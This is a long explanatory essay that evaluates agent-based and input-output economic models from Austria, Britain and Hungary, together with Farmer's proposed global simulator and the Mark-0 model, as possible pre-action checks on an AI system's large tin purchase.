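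Agents follow rules of thumb, many of which depend on a forecast of total output and a forecast of inflation. Everyone uses the same kind of formula for both. For output *Y*, it is

log *Y<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>* = *α* log *Y<sub>t−1</sub>* + *β*

where *Y<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>* is the output agents expect this quarter. They re-estimate *α* and *β* every quarter from the history of output, including the quarters already simulated. In practice *α* comes out close to 1, so agents expect output to go on growing at roughly its past rate. They ignore everything else, including interest rates and shortages of tin. Poledna, Miess and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people who cannot understand a complicated economy can still learn the best forecast of this simple form. The forecast is also partly self-fulfilling, because firms that expect growth plan to produce more, and output grows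 as long as they can find workers and materials.

Buyers visit sellers at random but are more likely to choose firms that are large or charge low prices. Some buyers therefore find that sellers have run out of goods, and some firms end the quarter with unsold stock.

### One simulated quarter

Each simulated quarter begins with the forecasts. If a furniture maker's customers wanted 1,000 tables last quarter and the formula gives growth of 0.5%, the firm plans to make 1,005 tables this quarter. The program adds random shocks to everyone's expectations and draws the quarter's exports, imports and government spending, each from a similar formula with its own shocks.

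Next the firm looks for money and workers. If it expects its bills to exceed its income and savings, it asks the bank for a loan, which the bank may refuse if the firm already owes too much or the bank has too little capital. If each worker makes 15 tables a quarter, the firm needs 67 workers. It has 66, so it advertises one job. The program goes through the firms in random order, and each firm picks from the applicants who are left.

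Then the firm produces. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, who rebuilt the model, write its output as the smallest of four quantities:

output = min(planned output, what its materials allow, what its workers allow, what its machines allow)

If the firm has filled its vacancy but has wood for only 990 tables, it makes 990. It can't use any wood it buys now until next quarter. Suppose households, other firms, public bodies and foreign customers then buy 980 of the tables, leaving ten in stock.

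Finally, the firm pays wages, taxes and interest, repays 5% of its debt and passes most of its remaining profit to its owner. A firm that has run out of both cash and net worth goes bankrupt, and a new one takes over its machines and part of its debts. The modellers simulate twelve such quarters 500 times with different random draws and use the average as their forecast.

### Three forecasting contests

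Poledna, Miess and colleagues ran forecasts with their agent-based model and four others, starting from each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and autumn 2019. The simplest of the four, an autoregression (AR), predicts each variable from its own previous value. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each of eight variables, including exports and euro-area GDP, from the previous quarter's values of all eight. A vector error-correction model (VECM) adds the assumption that some of these variables tend to return to a stable relationship with one another. The fourth is an equilibrium model of Austria and the euro area, of a type common at central banks.

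One contest set the agent-based model against the VAR and the VECM, and another set it against the AR and the equilibrium model. For a third contest, the modellers gave the models the actual future path of exports, imports and government spending (only exports and imports in the case of the equilibrium model). They published most results as percentage gains or losses against a benchmark. Converted into errors in percent of GDP, they look like this:

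| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 3 years | 3 years, with the future path given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 | 1.44 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 | 1.11 |
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| Equilibrium model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 | 0.97 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 | 1.26 |

Each figure is a root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count heavily. The agent-based model does not have the smallest error in any column. At three years it halves the VAR's error, but so does every other model, because VARs with many coefficients tend to forecast badly. The VECM, which is also purely statistical, had the smallest error at every horizon when the models had to forecast trade themselves.

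Few of these gaps are statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. Even at three years, where the agent-based model's error is half the VAR's, the gap is not significant, because a decade contains only about three separate three-year periods. The comparisons therefore support the modellers' modest claim that the agent-based model can compete, but they don't give a precise ranking of the models.

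For variables other than GDP, the errors against the AR and the equilibrium model were:

| Variable | AR, 1 quarter | Agent-based | Equilibrium | AR, 3 years | Agent-based | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Household consumption | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 2.74 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| Investment | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 6.01 | 6.35 | 5.99 |
| Interest rate | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

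The agent-based model forecasts inflation and interest rates about as accurately as the AR, and investment slightly less accurately. Compared with the equilibrium model, it is clearly more accurate on interest rates but less accurate on consumption. Its three-year error for exports is 62% lower than the VAR's, but this doesn't test its agents, since a separate formula generates exports and no simulated firm or household influences foreign demand.

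In the third contest, the modellers gave the agent-based model the future path of trade and government spending, which reduced its three-year GDP error from 2.97% to 1.26%. More than half of the original error therefore came from these quantities, which the simulated Austrians do not determine. The agent-based model also forecast consumption much better than the equilibrium model, but the modellers attributed most of that difference to their method. They had to alter the preferences of the equilibrium model's consumers to make it reproduce the known trade figures, and this worsened its consumption forecasts.

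Forecasts for single industries varied much more in accuracy. One quarter ahead, the agent-based model's error was 24% smaller than a VAR's for construction and 39% larger for real estate. Three years ahead, its real-estate error was almost four times the VAR's. Poledna, Miess and colleagues had expected difficulty with real estate because much of its recorded output is rent that statisticians impute. A pre-action check that limits the harm to any one industry would have to allow for these differences, even if the model forecasts GDP well.

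All the forecast comparisons used figures as later revised. Austrian input-output tables take four or five years to appear, so a forecaster in 2012 would have had to use tables from about 2007. Using the later data probably improved the agent-based model's results more than its rivals', since the rivals use no input-output tables.

### The lockdown forecast

In April 2020 the team used the model to estimate the damage from closing much of the Austrian economy until mid-May. They cut production in each industry based on how many of its workers had become unemployed in March, and assumed that about 65% of companies would use a government scheme that paid them to keep idle staff. They took their figures for the falls in exports and imports from Oxford Economics, a forecasting company. In the simulation GDP fell by slightly more than 6% in 2020, and the actual fall was 6.6%.

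This is an impressive result for a forecast made so early. Part of it is probably luck, because Austria locked down again in November and the scenario left that out. Some of the credit belongs to Oxford Economics, whose trade figures were an input.

The exercise is less informative about the effect of the lockdown itself. The comparison run contained no pandemic, so the gap of almost seven percentage points between the two runs combines the effects of the closures, the collapse in trade and the aid to companies. A government deciding whether to close restaurants during a pandemic needs to compare closing them with leaving them open in the same pandemic, when many customers would stay at home anyway. The operator of a pre-action check can make the same mistake by omitting from the baseline something that will happen whether or not the AI acts.

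The simulation did show where the damage would fall, with output in hotels and restaurants dropping by more than half in the second quarter and unemployment taking longer to recover than GDP. But firms in the model find new suppliers at random every quarter, so it cannot show what happens when a factory loses the one supplier it depends on. For this reason, other modellers studied lockdowns using maps of who supplies whom.

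### Canada, Italy and 38 other tests

The agent-based model's best result comes from Canada, where economists adapted it for the Bank of Canada and compared it with ToTEM III, the bank's main equilibrium model. Poledna and Kaniovski reproduce the forecast errors for 2010–2019. Three years ahead, the agent-based model's GDP forecasts were off by 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for a VAR and 3.0% for ToTEM III. It also beat ToTEM III on GDP at every shorter horizon, but ToTEM III was better on inflation and exports at all horizons. Both models did about 50% worse than the VAR at predicting consumption one quarter ahead. The comparison doesn't include a simple AR, which was harder to beat in Austria.

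The Bank of Italy has also published a free version of the model, called BeforeIT.jl, and the consultancy Deloitte uses a commercial one. In a February 2026 presentation, Poledna and Kaniovski show simulations of the euro area during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In one set, agents expect a global downturn and the modellers supply the path of exports. These simulations may help explain how the crisis spread through Europe, but a forecaster in 2006 would have had to guess both the downturn and the path of exports.

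Di Domenico and colleagues applied the model to Italy, a harder test than Austria's fairly calm decade. One quarter ahead, its GDP error was 38% larger than an AR model's, a statistically significant difference, and its consumption error was 50% larger. Three years ahead, its GDP error was 14% smaller than the AR model's, but that difference could be due to chance. The model did not predict the recession during the 2011–2013 debt crisis, and its forecasts soon converged on the same average growth whether they started from good or bad quarters. It beat the AR model most clearly on government spending, which again comes from a separate formula.

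One experiment varied the number of agents in the Austrian model, in steps from one per real person down to one per 100,000 people. Accuracy barely changed. At three years, the full-size model's GDP error was 2.9% larger than an AR model's, and the smallest model's was 4.9% larger. Di Domenico and colleagues attribute this to the agents' similarity. All households follow the same spending rule, all firms in an industry use the same production recipe, and everyone shares one growth forecast, so adding more agents does little to improve a forecast of the total.

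Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, tried to make the agents more varied and the rules more flexible. They added a housing market and households that differ in age, income and wealth, with each agent representing 1,000 real ones. They also adjusted seven parameters that can't be read from statistics, such as how far a shortage of workers makes a firm lower its production target. To do this, they ran the model with many combinations of values and trained neural networks to find which combinations would produce growth rates like those a country had recorded from 1990 to early 2013.

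They then forecast from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. In 33 of the 38 countries, their model had smaller errors than the Austrian model for every variable they examined: GDP, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment. It also beat an autoregressive model overall. For each country and starting quarter, they also estimated which of the two agent-based models made the actual data more probable, and theirs did in about 65% of cases. This is good evidence that the original model could be improved, although the lead is less decisive than 33 out of 38 suggests.

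### Can so many parameters fit anything?

Critics have long objected that agent-based models have too many parameters. A firm may have only one way to maximise its profit, but it could follow countless rules of thumb instead, so a modeller can keep changing the rules and numbers until the output resembles any history. The economist Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality".

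Poledna, Miess and colleagues reply that they had little freedom to adjust the model. Tax rates, production recipes and spending shares come straight from the accounts, and the formulas for trade and government spending are estimated from past data. They also tested the model on out-of-sample forecasts, where a model that only fitted past data would do badly.

The reply succeeds against the charge that they tuned the model until it fitted. It does not show that the model would respond correctly to a new policy. National accounts record totals, and a modeller still has to decide how individual people behave. Suppose that in every past year workers and investors each gained €1 billion of income, and together they spent €1.4 billion of it. Two settings fit this invented history perfectly:

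| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extra income that workers spend | 70% | 90% |
| Share of extra income that investors spend | 70% | 50% |
| Extra spending when each group gains €1 billion | €1.4 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Extra spending when a tax moves €1 billion from investors to workers | none | €0.4 billion |

More years of the same history would not help a modeller choose between A and B, because both groups' incomes always rose together. Under the tax they no longer do, and the two settings give different predictions of whether it stimulates the economy. The Austrian model is like setting A in that every household spends the same 94%, so moving income from one household to another has no direct effect on total spending. Di Domenico and colleagues suggest letting poorer households spend a larger share, which seems more realistic, but a modeller cannot work out how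 much larger from the 94% figure for all households together.

The choice of rules leaves as much freedom as the choice of numbers. Di Domenico and colleagues replaced the rule by which Italian firms plan their output. In one version, firms simply aimed to make what customers had wanted the quarter before. In others, they followed the trend:

planned output = last quarter's demand + *w* × (last quarter's demand − demand the quarter before)

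with *w* set at either 0.3 or 1.3. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the GDP forecasts at any horizon.

The rules nevertheless imply very different reactions to a shock. While demand for a firm's solder stays at 100 tonnes, the firm plans to make 100 tonnes under all three rules. If a tin shortage then cuts demand to 90, a firm that copies last quarter's demand plans 90 tonnes, a weak trend-follower plans 87 and a strong one plans 77. With one worker per tonne, they would lay off 10, 13 and 23 people respectively. Di Domenico and colleagues compared forecasts and did not test policies, and later quarters in a full simulation could widen or narrow these gaps. But forecasting accuracy alone would give someone little reason to choose one of these rules over another.

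One sensible response is to simulate a proposed action under every set of rules and parameters that fits past data about equally well. If the tin purchase stays within the job-loss limit under all of them, the operator has better grounds for approving it. If it stays within the limit under only some, the result depends on the choice of model, which a single simulation would not show.

### Harm that a good forecaster can miss

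An autoregressive (AR) model predicts Austrian GDP about as well as the agent-based model does, even though it does not represent firms or tin and so could not be used to check a tin purchase. The similar accuracy is unsurprising because, as Di Domenico and colleagues point out, the agent-based model is itself driven by autoregressions, which supply its agents' expectations as well as its trade and government spending.

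Choosing a model for its forecasts can even remove a mechanism that the check needs. Wiese and colleagues allowed firms to raise their prices when their costs or demand for their goods rose, and used calibration to set the strength of each effect. In all 38 countries, the best setting for both was zero. With these settings, firms change their prices only in line with a forecast of general inflation. That may be fine for predicting GDP, but a can maker in this model would not charge more when tin became expensive, so buyers of canned food would appear to be unaffected.

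The model's treatment of credit has a similar problem. Poledna, Miess and colleagues describe how one bankruptcy could spread, as the bank's losses reduce its lending and other firms cut back. When Di Domenico and colleagues ran the model for 50 simulated years, they found that this channel had little effect, because a firm that cannot get a loan overdraws its account and carries on with its plans. In some runs the bank's net worth turned negative and the economy kept growing. A tin trader's default would therefore do far less damage in the simulation than it might in reality, and ten years of GDP forecasts had not revealed this flaw.

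The other gap is in how the model treats the rest of the world. Austria's exports equal about 52% of its GDP and its imports about 48%, but the model draws both from formulas that do not respond to anything the simulated Austrians do. The modellers justify this on the grounds that Austria is too small to affect world prices. That assumption is reasonable for studying an Austrian lockdown, but wrong for checking an AI system's purchase of a tenth of the world's tin, wherever the system's owner is based. In the model, import prices follow Austrian prices for the same kind of goods, so the purchase could not make imported tin more expensive for Austrian firms by raising the world price.

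Harm to people abroad cannot appear either, because the model has no foreign workers or households. The model also leaves out the effect of that harm on Austria's exports. If an action made Austria's foreign customers poorer and they bought 1% less from Austria, Austrian firms would lose sales worth about 0.5% of GDP. GDP itself would fall by less, because some exports contain imported parts. In the simulation, exports would be the same with and without the action, so the paired runs would show no loss.

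An operator could assume lower exports over time in the run that includes the action, much as the lockdown team used figures from Oxford Economics. But someone would first have to estimate the harm abroad by other means, and the simulation could only show its effects inside Austria. Wiese and colleagues' model can in principle simulate several countries at once, although their published tests pair each country with a single trading partner that represents the rest of the world. They plan eventually to run all 38 countries together, so that a slump in one can reduce another's exports and then affect the first country again through trade.

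## Tracing disruption through suppliers in Britain and Hungary

A large tin purchase can stop work at a factory that buys no tin, if the factory's circuit-board maker depends on a solder supplier. The Austrian model would miss most of this disruption because it chooses suppliers at random, but two other projects followed shortages from supplier to customer. In 2020 a team based mostly in Oxford simulated how Britain's first Covid lockdown would affect 55 connected industries, and its forecast of the total damage was nearly exact. A later study used tax records from almost every company in Hungary to measure how much damage a simulation misses when it treats each industry as a single firm.

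### Britain, one day at a time

*Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) represents each British industry as a single firm and all consumers as a single household. The model is therefore not fully agent-based, but it runs one day at a time, and shortages can develop as it runs.

Every day an industry places orders with its suppliers. For each input, it orders

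what it needs to meet yesterday's demand + (target stock − actual stock) ÷ 10

so it replaces most of any missing stock within about two weeks. It then produces as much as its customers want, unless it lacks workers or a critical input. If it cannot fill every order, each customer gets the same fraction of what it asked for. An industry that is short of orders or materials lays off staff, and households with lower incomes spend less, which reduces orders further.

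Stocks delay the harm from a shortage. Suppose makers of cans use 10 tonnes of tin a day and hold 200 tonnes in stock, and a shortage cuts their deliveries to 5 tonnes a day. They can work normally for 40 days while the stock runs down, and then their output drops by half. A simulation of only the first month would show no drop in output.

The modellers also had to decide which inputs an industry can do without. Standard input-output analysis assumes that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so running out of any one of them stops production. The steel industry buys restaurant meals, so under this assumption closing restaurants would shut steelworks. The opposite assumption, that any input can replace any other, would let a steelworks use restaurant meals instead of iron. For a more realistic assumption, the team asked the data company IHS Markit to survey its industry analysts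 about whether each industry could keep operating for two months without each of its inputs. The analysts rated 477 inputs critical, 365 important and 2,388 not critical, according to *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022). Electricity and gas were critical for 60% of industries.

The model keeps prices fixed, which the team justified by saying that prices moved little during the lockdown. This is a serious limitation for checking an AI's purchases. In the tin example, much of the harm comes through higher prices, but this model could only show a solder shop running short of tin, not finding it too expensive to buy.

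### A nearly exact forecast

To simulate the lockdown, the modellers estimated the share of workers in each industry who could not work from home and did not have essential jobs. If 40% of an industry's workers could work from home and half had essential jobs, the industry lost 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of its labour. The modellers used Italy's list of essential industries because they could not get a British one. They also cut demand for things like restaurant meals and travel, using estimates the US Congressional Budget Office made in 2006 for a future pandemic.

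The forecast, published on 21 May 2020, put GDP in the second quarter 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1%. (A table in the 2022 paper swaps these two figures, but the error is 0.6 percentage points either way.) The Bank of England had forecast a fall of about 30%. The median of other forecasts was a fall of 16.6% from the first quarter of 2020, or about 18% from the end of 2019. All these forecasts date from May, when the lockdown was already well under way.

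Some of the accuracy was luck, as the team's own post-mortem suggests. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, reran the model with six versions of the lockdown's effect on workers and five assumptions about missing inputs. These are some of the errors in the predicted fall in output, in percentage points:

| Assumption about missing inputs | Only the closures that British law required | The Italian list, as in the forecast |
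|---|---|---|
| Any missing input stops production | 4–6 too deep | about 30 too deep |
| Missing critical inputs stop production, and important ones can halve it | 8–12 too shallow | less than 1 off |
| Any input can replace any other | 8–12 too shallow | about 5 too shallow |

British law closed restaurants and many shops but let factories stay open, so on average it removed only 3% of an industry's labour. Many firms, including almost all car plants, closed without being required to, so the Italian list described British behaviour better than British law did. The modellers avoided the mistake of simulating only the legal restrictions by accident, and the operator of a pre-action check could easily make a similar one. People's response to an AI system's action may be much larger than the action itself, and a simulation that starts from the planned action alone will then understate the harm.

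Better data did not improve the forecast of the total. The original model used American figures for stocks and assumed that firms could do without inputs in the "important" category. With British stock figures and a few other corrections, but the same assumption about inputs, the error rose from 0.6 points to 2.5, so errors in the original had probably cancelled each other out. The version in the table's middle row removes most of the larger error, but the modellers chose it after seeing the British results.

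The forecasts for single industries were much less accurate. The original model was off by an average of 13.5 percentage points and the updated model by 11.8, at a time when total output was down by about 23%. The updated model put car production at 63% of its normal level when it was just above 20%, and air transport at around 50% when it was 3%. The car forecast was too high partly because factories abroad had also closed, and the model assumes that imported parts never run out. An operator would have to change that assumption before using the model to check a tin purchase, because in the model a country that mines no tin would never run short.

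The model traced some indirect losses correctly, which is the ability a pre-action check most needs. A group of scientific and professional services lost only 3% of its labour directly, yet its output fell by about a quarter because other businesses ordered less from it. Public administration also lost very little labour, but it barely shrank because the government kept paying for it. The model predicted both outcomes. It also predicted that makers of cement and plaster would recover in June as builders, who buy almost half of their output, went back to work. The modellers picked these examples after the event, so the examples are weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual output across all industries. The direct shocks alone could account for a good part of that correlation.

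### Choosing what to reopen

The 2020 paper was meant to help the government decide how to end the lockdown, so it was an attempt to check a policy before carrying it out. The modellers simulated several plans from the same starting point and compared GDP a month later with its level before the lockdown.

| Plan | GDP after a month, % of pre-lockdown level |
|---|---|
| Keep the lockdown | 74 |
| Reopen manufacturing, construction, farming, mining and utilities | 76 |
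| Reopen everything except industries that serve consumers in person | 82 |
| Reopen everything | 84 |

GDP stood at 75% when the plans began, but the third plan's 8-point benefit is measured against a continued lockdown. The accurate GDP forecast does not confirm this figure, because the forecast assumed a policy very close to the one the government adopted.

For each plan the team also estimated the reproduction number, the number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1. Under the third plan it rose only slightly, but opening the schools as well very likely pushed it above 1. Pichler and colleagues therefore favoured the third plan, with schools open only to children whose parents needed childcare in order to work.

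The ranking of the plans is more trustworthy than their reproduction numbers. The team estimated about 0.90 for the lockdown, but a survey of people's daily contacts implied 0.62, so they multiplied every plan's figure by 0.62/0.90. An original estimate of 1.2 would become 0.83. This adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged but can bring a plan under the limit.

In the simulation, reopening only a few industries can lower total output. Suppose screw makers under lockdown produce 100 boxes a day, and radio makers use them all to build 100 radios. Toy makers then reopen and also order 100 boxes. Each group gets 50, because suppliers in the model share scarce goods in proportion to orders. But toys also need plastic, and there is only enough for 10 toys a day. Total output falls from 100 radios to 50 radios and 10 toys, while unused screws pile up in the toy makers' warehouses. The simulation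 is useful here because a planner could easily overlook this effect. The size of the effect depends heavily on the sharing rule, though, since a real screw maker might call its customers to find out who can use the screws.

The analysts' ratings can matter just as much. In another of the post-mortem's experiments, only one industry lost labour. Repair and installation makes up less than 0.5% of the British economy, but when it lost 80% of its workers, total output fell by about half within a month. The same cut to a group of other services, which make up 3% of the economy, reduced output by only 6%. The first result might be a valuable warning about a small industry that everyone relies on, or it might be an artefact of the ratings, because real repairers would fix the most urgent machines first. There is no way to tell which, since no comparable loss of labour has happened.

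Simpler measures of an industry's importance were a poor substitute for the simulation. The output multiplier estimates how much activity an extra pound of demand for one industry creates across the economy, but Pichler and colleagues found that it did not help predict the damage when demand fell. The number of production stages between an industry and the final consumer was a better predictor.

### Two solder makers in one industry

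The British model simulates whole industries, which can hide harm to individual firms. Suppose two companies each make half of a country's solder. One sells only to a pacemaker factory, whose licence allows no other brand, and the other sells to plumbers. If a tin shortage closes the first company, the factory stops, but if it closes the second, the factory carries on as normal. An industry-level model includes only the fall in total solder output, so it wrongly predicts in both cases that pacemaker production will halve.

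Those two errors would cancel out on average if a product needed only one input, but they don't when it needs two. Suppose two pacemaker factories of equal size each need solder and casings. Factory 1 buys solder from company A and casings from company C, while factory 2 buys solder from B and casings from D. One solder company and one casing company then close.

| Companies that close | Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Pacemaker output lost |
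|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | stops | works | 50% |
| B and D | works | stops | 50% |
| A and D | stops | stops | 100% |
| B and C | stops | stops | 100% |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average loss is 75%. In an industry-level model, half the solder and half the casings remain, so it predicts a 50% loss every time. This amounts to assuming that the remaining solder and casings always end up in the same factory.

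*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of grouping firms by industry, using a Hungarian network of 243,399 firms and 1,104,141 supplier relationships. On average, two firms in the same industry had less than a quarter of their purchases in common, even when their suppliers were compared only by industry. The overlap in their sales was similarly small.

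The researchers measured how hard Covid had hit each firm by the drop in its workforce between January and May 2020. A firm that lost 20% of its staff could produce at most 80% of its usual output. They then simulated how the losses spread to suppliers and customers, first through the network of firms and then through the same network merged into 86 industries. They also created 1,000 alternative shocks that hit each industry exactly as hard as the real one but spread the damage differently among its firms.

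| Initial shock | Loss of output, firm by firm | Loss of output, by industry | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real job losses | 11.5% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Average of 1,000 alternatives | 11.9% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Worst of the 1,000 | 15.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

The study's headline figure, an understatement of up to 37%, comes from the worst of 1,000 invented shocks. The understatement for the real shock is less than half as large. The worst case still matters to anyone who sets a limit on rare disasters, because an industry-level model produces the same result for all 1,000 shocks and cannot show that some are far more dangerous than others.

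Every figure in the table comes from a simulation, so the study shows that the two methods disagree, but not that the detailed one is right. Hungarian GDP fell by 14.2% in the second quarter of 2020, but that can't be compared directly with the simulation's results, which measure lost revenue. The starting shock is also questionable. By May some firms had presumably cut staff because their customers or suppliers were in trouble, and spreading those losses through the network would count them twice. Diem and colleagues argue that the May figures mostly reflect the first impact, because Hungarian workers get two months' notice. Any double counting would affect both simulations.

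Merging firms into industries understates losses even when recipes are not fixed. When the researchers let every firm replace any input with any other, the firm-by-firm losses ranged from 9.5% to 10.8%, and the industry-level loss was 5.5%. For the real shock, an equilibrium model, in which prices adjust, gave losses of 7.1% at the firm level and 5.5% at the industry level. The two-input example can therefore explain only part of the gap, and Diem and colleagues say it is still unclear when, in general, merging firms understates losses.

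The errors for single industries were larger. On average, the industry-level model understated losses in electronics manufacturing by 59.5% and overstated them in one branch of finance by 150%. An operator who used the model to enforce a separate limit for each industry would miss some harms and block some harmless actions.

This seems inconsistent with the British forecast, which used only 55 industries and got the national total almost exactly right. The British model may have understated how far losses spread, with an initial shock that was too large offsetting the error. Checking only the total would not reveal either error.

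### What supplier records leave out

To check an AI's purchases, an economic digital twin would need records like Hungary's, which are among the best in the world. They come from value added tax returns and show which firm paid which, how much, and in what quarter. Since mid-2018 they have covered any pair of firms whose trade involves more than 100,000 forints (about €250) of tax. Japan and Belgium have records of similar or larger size.

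The Hungarian data still have considerable gaps. They do not give an industry for 62,782 of the firms, about a quarter, so the researchers had to put them all in one leftover category. Employment figures exist for only about 160,000 firms, and the researchers filled in the rest with values from similar companies. They also dropped any supplier relationship without trades in at least two different quarters, which removed nearly half of the links but only about 10% of the money. This filter is sensible for studying normal production, but because it removes one-off deals, it is less suitable for checking an AI system that suddenly buys a huge amount of tin from a dealer it has never used.

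The network leaves out all foreign trade, so a Hungarian solder maker that buys its tin abroad appears to need no tin. Invoices also contain little information about contract terms, such as which customer has priority in a shortage or whether a supplier can cancel. Informal work leaves no invoice, so a repairer who takes cash and reports nothing could lose all their income without affecting the simulation.

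Finding out what firms could replace in an emergency is harder still. Diem and colleagues took their list of essential inputs from the same survey of analysts that the British team used, so opinions about some 56 industries determine which inputs the model treats as essential for 243,399 firms. Tax records would show that the pacemaker factory buys from only one solder company, but not whether it could switch to the other, which determines whether it closes. Diem and colleagues suggest surveying firms on a large scale. This would help, although many managers may not know what they could replace until they have to try.

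Some of these data go out of date much faster than others. The British team used input-output tables from 2014 to forecast 2020, and Pichler and colleagues defend this by arguing that the mix of inputs an industry uses changes slowly. The same is roughly true of what a Hungarian firm buys from one year to the next. But a factory can change its solder supplier in a week and empty its warehouse in a day. The Hungarian network is a snapshot of a whole year, and the British team's only data on stocks came from a survey of their usual levels, so neither project comes close to a digital twin.

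Access to data may be the biggest obstacle. Diem and colleagues note that few countries have such data and that researchers can rarely use them. Hungary's are available through its central bank, and *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses in rapid decarbonization* (2023) uses them to study ways of cutting emissions quickly. A company that runs a purchasing AI has no comparable access to its competitors' tax records, and there are good reasons not to give it any. A map of which firms many others depend on would help an AI avoid damaging them, but a ruthless trader could use it to choose which supplier to buy out. The central bank could instead run the simulation itself and tell the company only whether its purchase had passed. Even then, a company could learn a lot about its competitors by submitting hundreds of slightly different purchases.

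### A simulator of every company

J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford who worked on the British model, wants to simulate every company in the world. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that he puts the cost at $100 million. Each company would be an agent that follows simple rules, learns by machine learning and adapts as conditions change, according to *A világgazdaság AI-szuperszimulátora menthetné meg a Földet a klímaválságtól*, an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. Farmer hopes to have a working model within five to ten years.

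Farmer argues that the simulator would be well worth its $100 million price. By one estimate the 2008 financial crash cost the world $10 trillion, so a model that reduced the loss by just 1% would have saved $100 billion, a thousand times its price. This assumes that the model would have given a clear warning and that somebody would have acted on it. The money may also be easier to get than the data, because most of the records that would link the world's companies to their suppliers belong to tax authorities, and paying for the simulator would not give its builders access to them.

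None of the Austrian, British and Hungarian models can follow harm across a border and back. A global simulator would at least be able to do that. If it covered mines, smelters and can makers in every country, it could in principle trace the effects of the tin purchase through the whole supply chain.

So far, Farmer's team has a model of the energy sector. According to Qubit, it covers 30,000 companies and 160,000 assets, such as oil rigs and power stations, and draws on 25 years of operating data. Energy is a good place to start because much of the equipment is large, lasts for decades and is hard to hide. Solder shops are small and open and close frequently, so success with power stations would not show that the method works for solder shops.

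The Oxford group is also using an agent-based model for a real policy decision. Britain sets legal limits on its greenhouse gas emissions, called carbon budgets, and the government planned to set the seventh, for 2038 to 2042, in June 2026. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports that this budget would be the first to come with an assessment of its effects on growth, jobs, inflation and inequality. INET Oxford, where Farmer works, set aside 12 months for the project and is running it with the government's energy department. The assessment was still in progress in February 2026.

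The project is much closer to a pre-action check than the global simulator is, because it is meant to estimate side effects before the government commits itself. It will also be very hard to evaluate, partly because the budget period does not end until 2042.

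## A small model economy in which policy causes a collapse

Unlike the Austrian, British and Hungarian models, which start from detailed data on real economies, Mark-0 starts from a handful of invented rules. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013) built it to find out what kinds of behaviour a very simple model economy can produce, not to forecast any country's GDP. In *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, they found tipping points, where a small change in one number takes the economy from full employment to mass unemployment. In a later version of the model, a central bank that is trying to help the economy can cause this collapse.

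Tipping points are a serious problem for a pre-action check because an operator who misjudges some quantity by 10% may expect a harmless result and cause a collapse. If harm grew in proportion to the action, the same error would throw off the estimate of harm by only about 10%, and the operator could allow for it.

### Firms that fire faster than they hire

Mark-0 has thousands of firms and a single group of households, which typically budgets half of its savings and wages for spending in each time step. Each worker makes one unit of goods, which spoils if nobody buys it. If a firm makes *Y* units and customers want *D*, its next output is

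*Y* + *η*<sub>+</sub> × (*D* − *Y*) if customers want more than it made

*Y* − *η*<sub>−</sub> × (*Y* − *D*) if they want less

Here *η*<sub>+</sub> is the firm's hiring speed and *η*<sub>−</sub> is its firing speed. A firm with 100 workers, orders for 120 units and a hiring speed of 0.25 hires five people, as long as enough are unemployed. A firm that cannot meet demand also raises its price by a small random amount if it charges less than average, and a firm with unsold goods cuts its price if it charges more than average.

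The economy's outcome depends mostly on *R* = *η*<sub>+</sub>/*η*<sub>−</sub>, the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each, and a price change moves 20 orders from one to the other. With a hiring speed of 0.25 and a firing speed of 0.5, the firm that lost orders fires ten people and the other hires five. Total demand has not changed, but five fewer people have jobs. Those five have no wages to spend, so demand falls in the next step. Further price changes keep moving orders between firms, and the losses add up until almost nobody works. If firms hire faster than they fire, the same price changes create jobs until everyone has one.

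The boundary between these outcomes lies slightly below *R* = 1. When firms adjust slowly, it is approximately

*R<sub>c</sub>* ≈ 1 − *γ*(2 + *β*)² / [2(1 + *β*)]

where *γ* is the largest price change in one step and *β* measures how strongly households prefer cheaper firms. With *γ* = 0.1 and *β* = 2, this gives 0.73. In simulations with those values, the economy reached full employment at *R* = 1.67 and full unemployment at *R* = 0.6. If firms can borrow without limit, unemployment jumps from 0 to 100% at the boundary.

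No real economy ends with everyone out of work. Bouchaud (2024) explains in *Navigating through Economic Complexity* that the model's rules are reasonable only while the economy behaves normally, because central banks and others would act differently after a collapse. The model is therefore better at showing how a collapse might begin than how deep it would be.

Firms may fire faster than they hire because they overreact to bad news, or because they need new machinery before they can hire. In Mark I, the older model that Mark-0 simplifies, expensive loans slow hiring, and the economy collapses when the baseline interest rate rises above 2.1%. Wiese and colleagues' much larger model also has separate hiring and firing speeds, so modellers could search it for a similar boundary.

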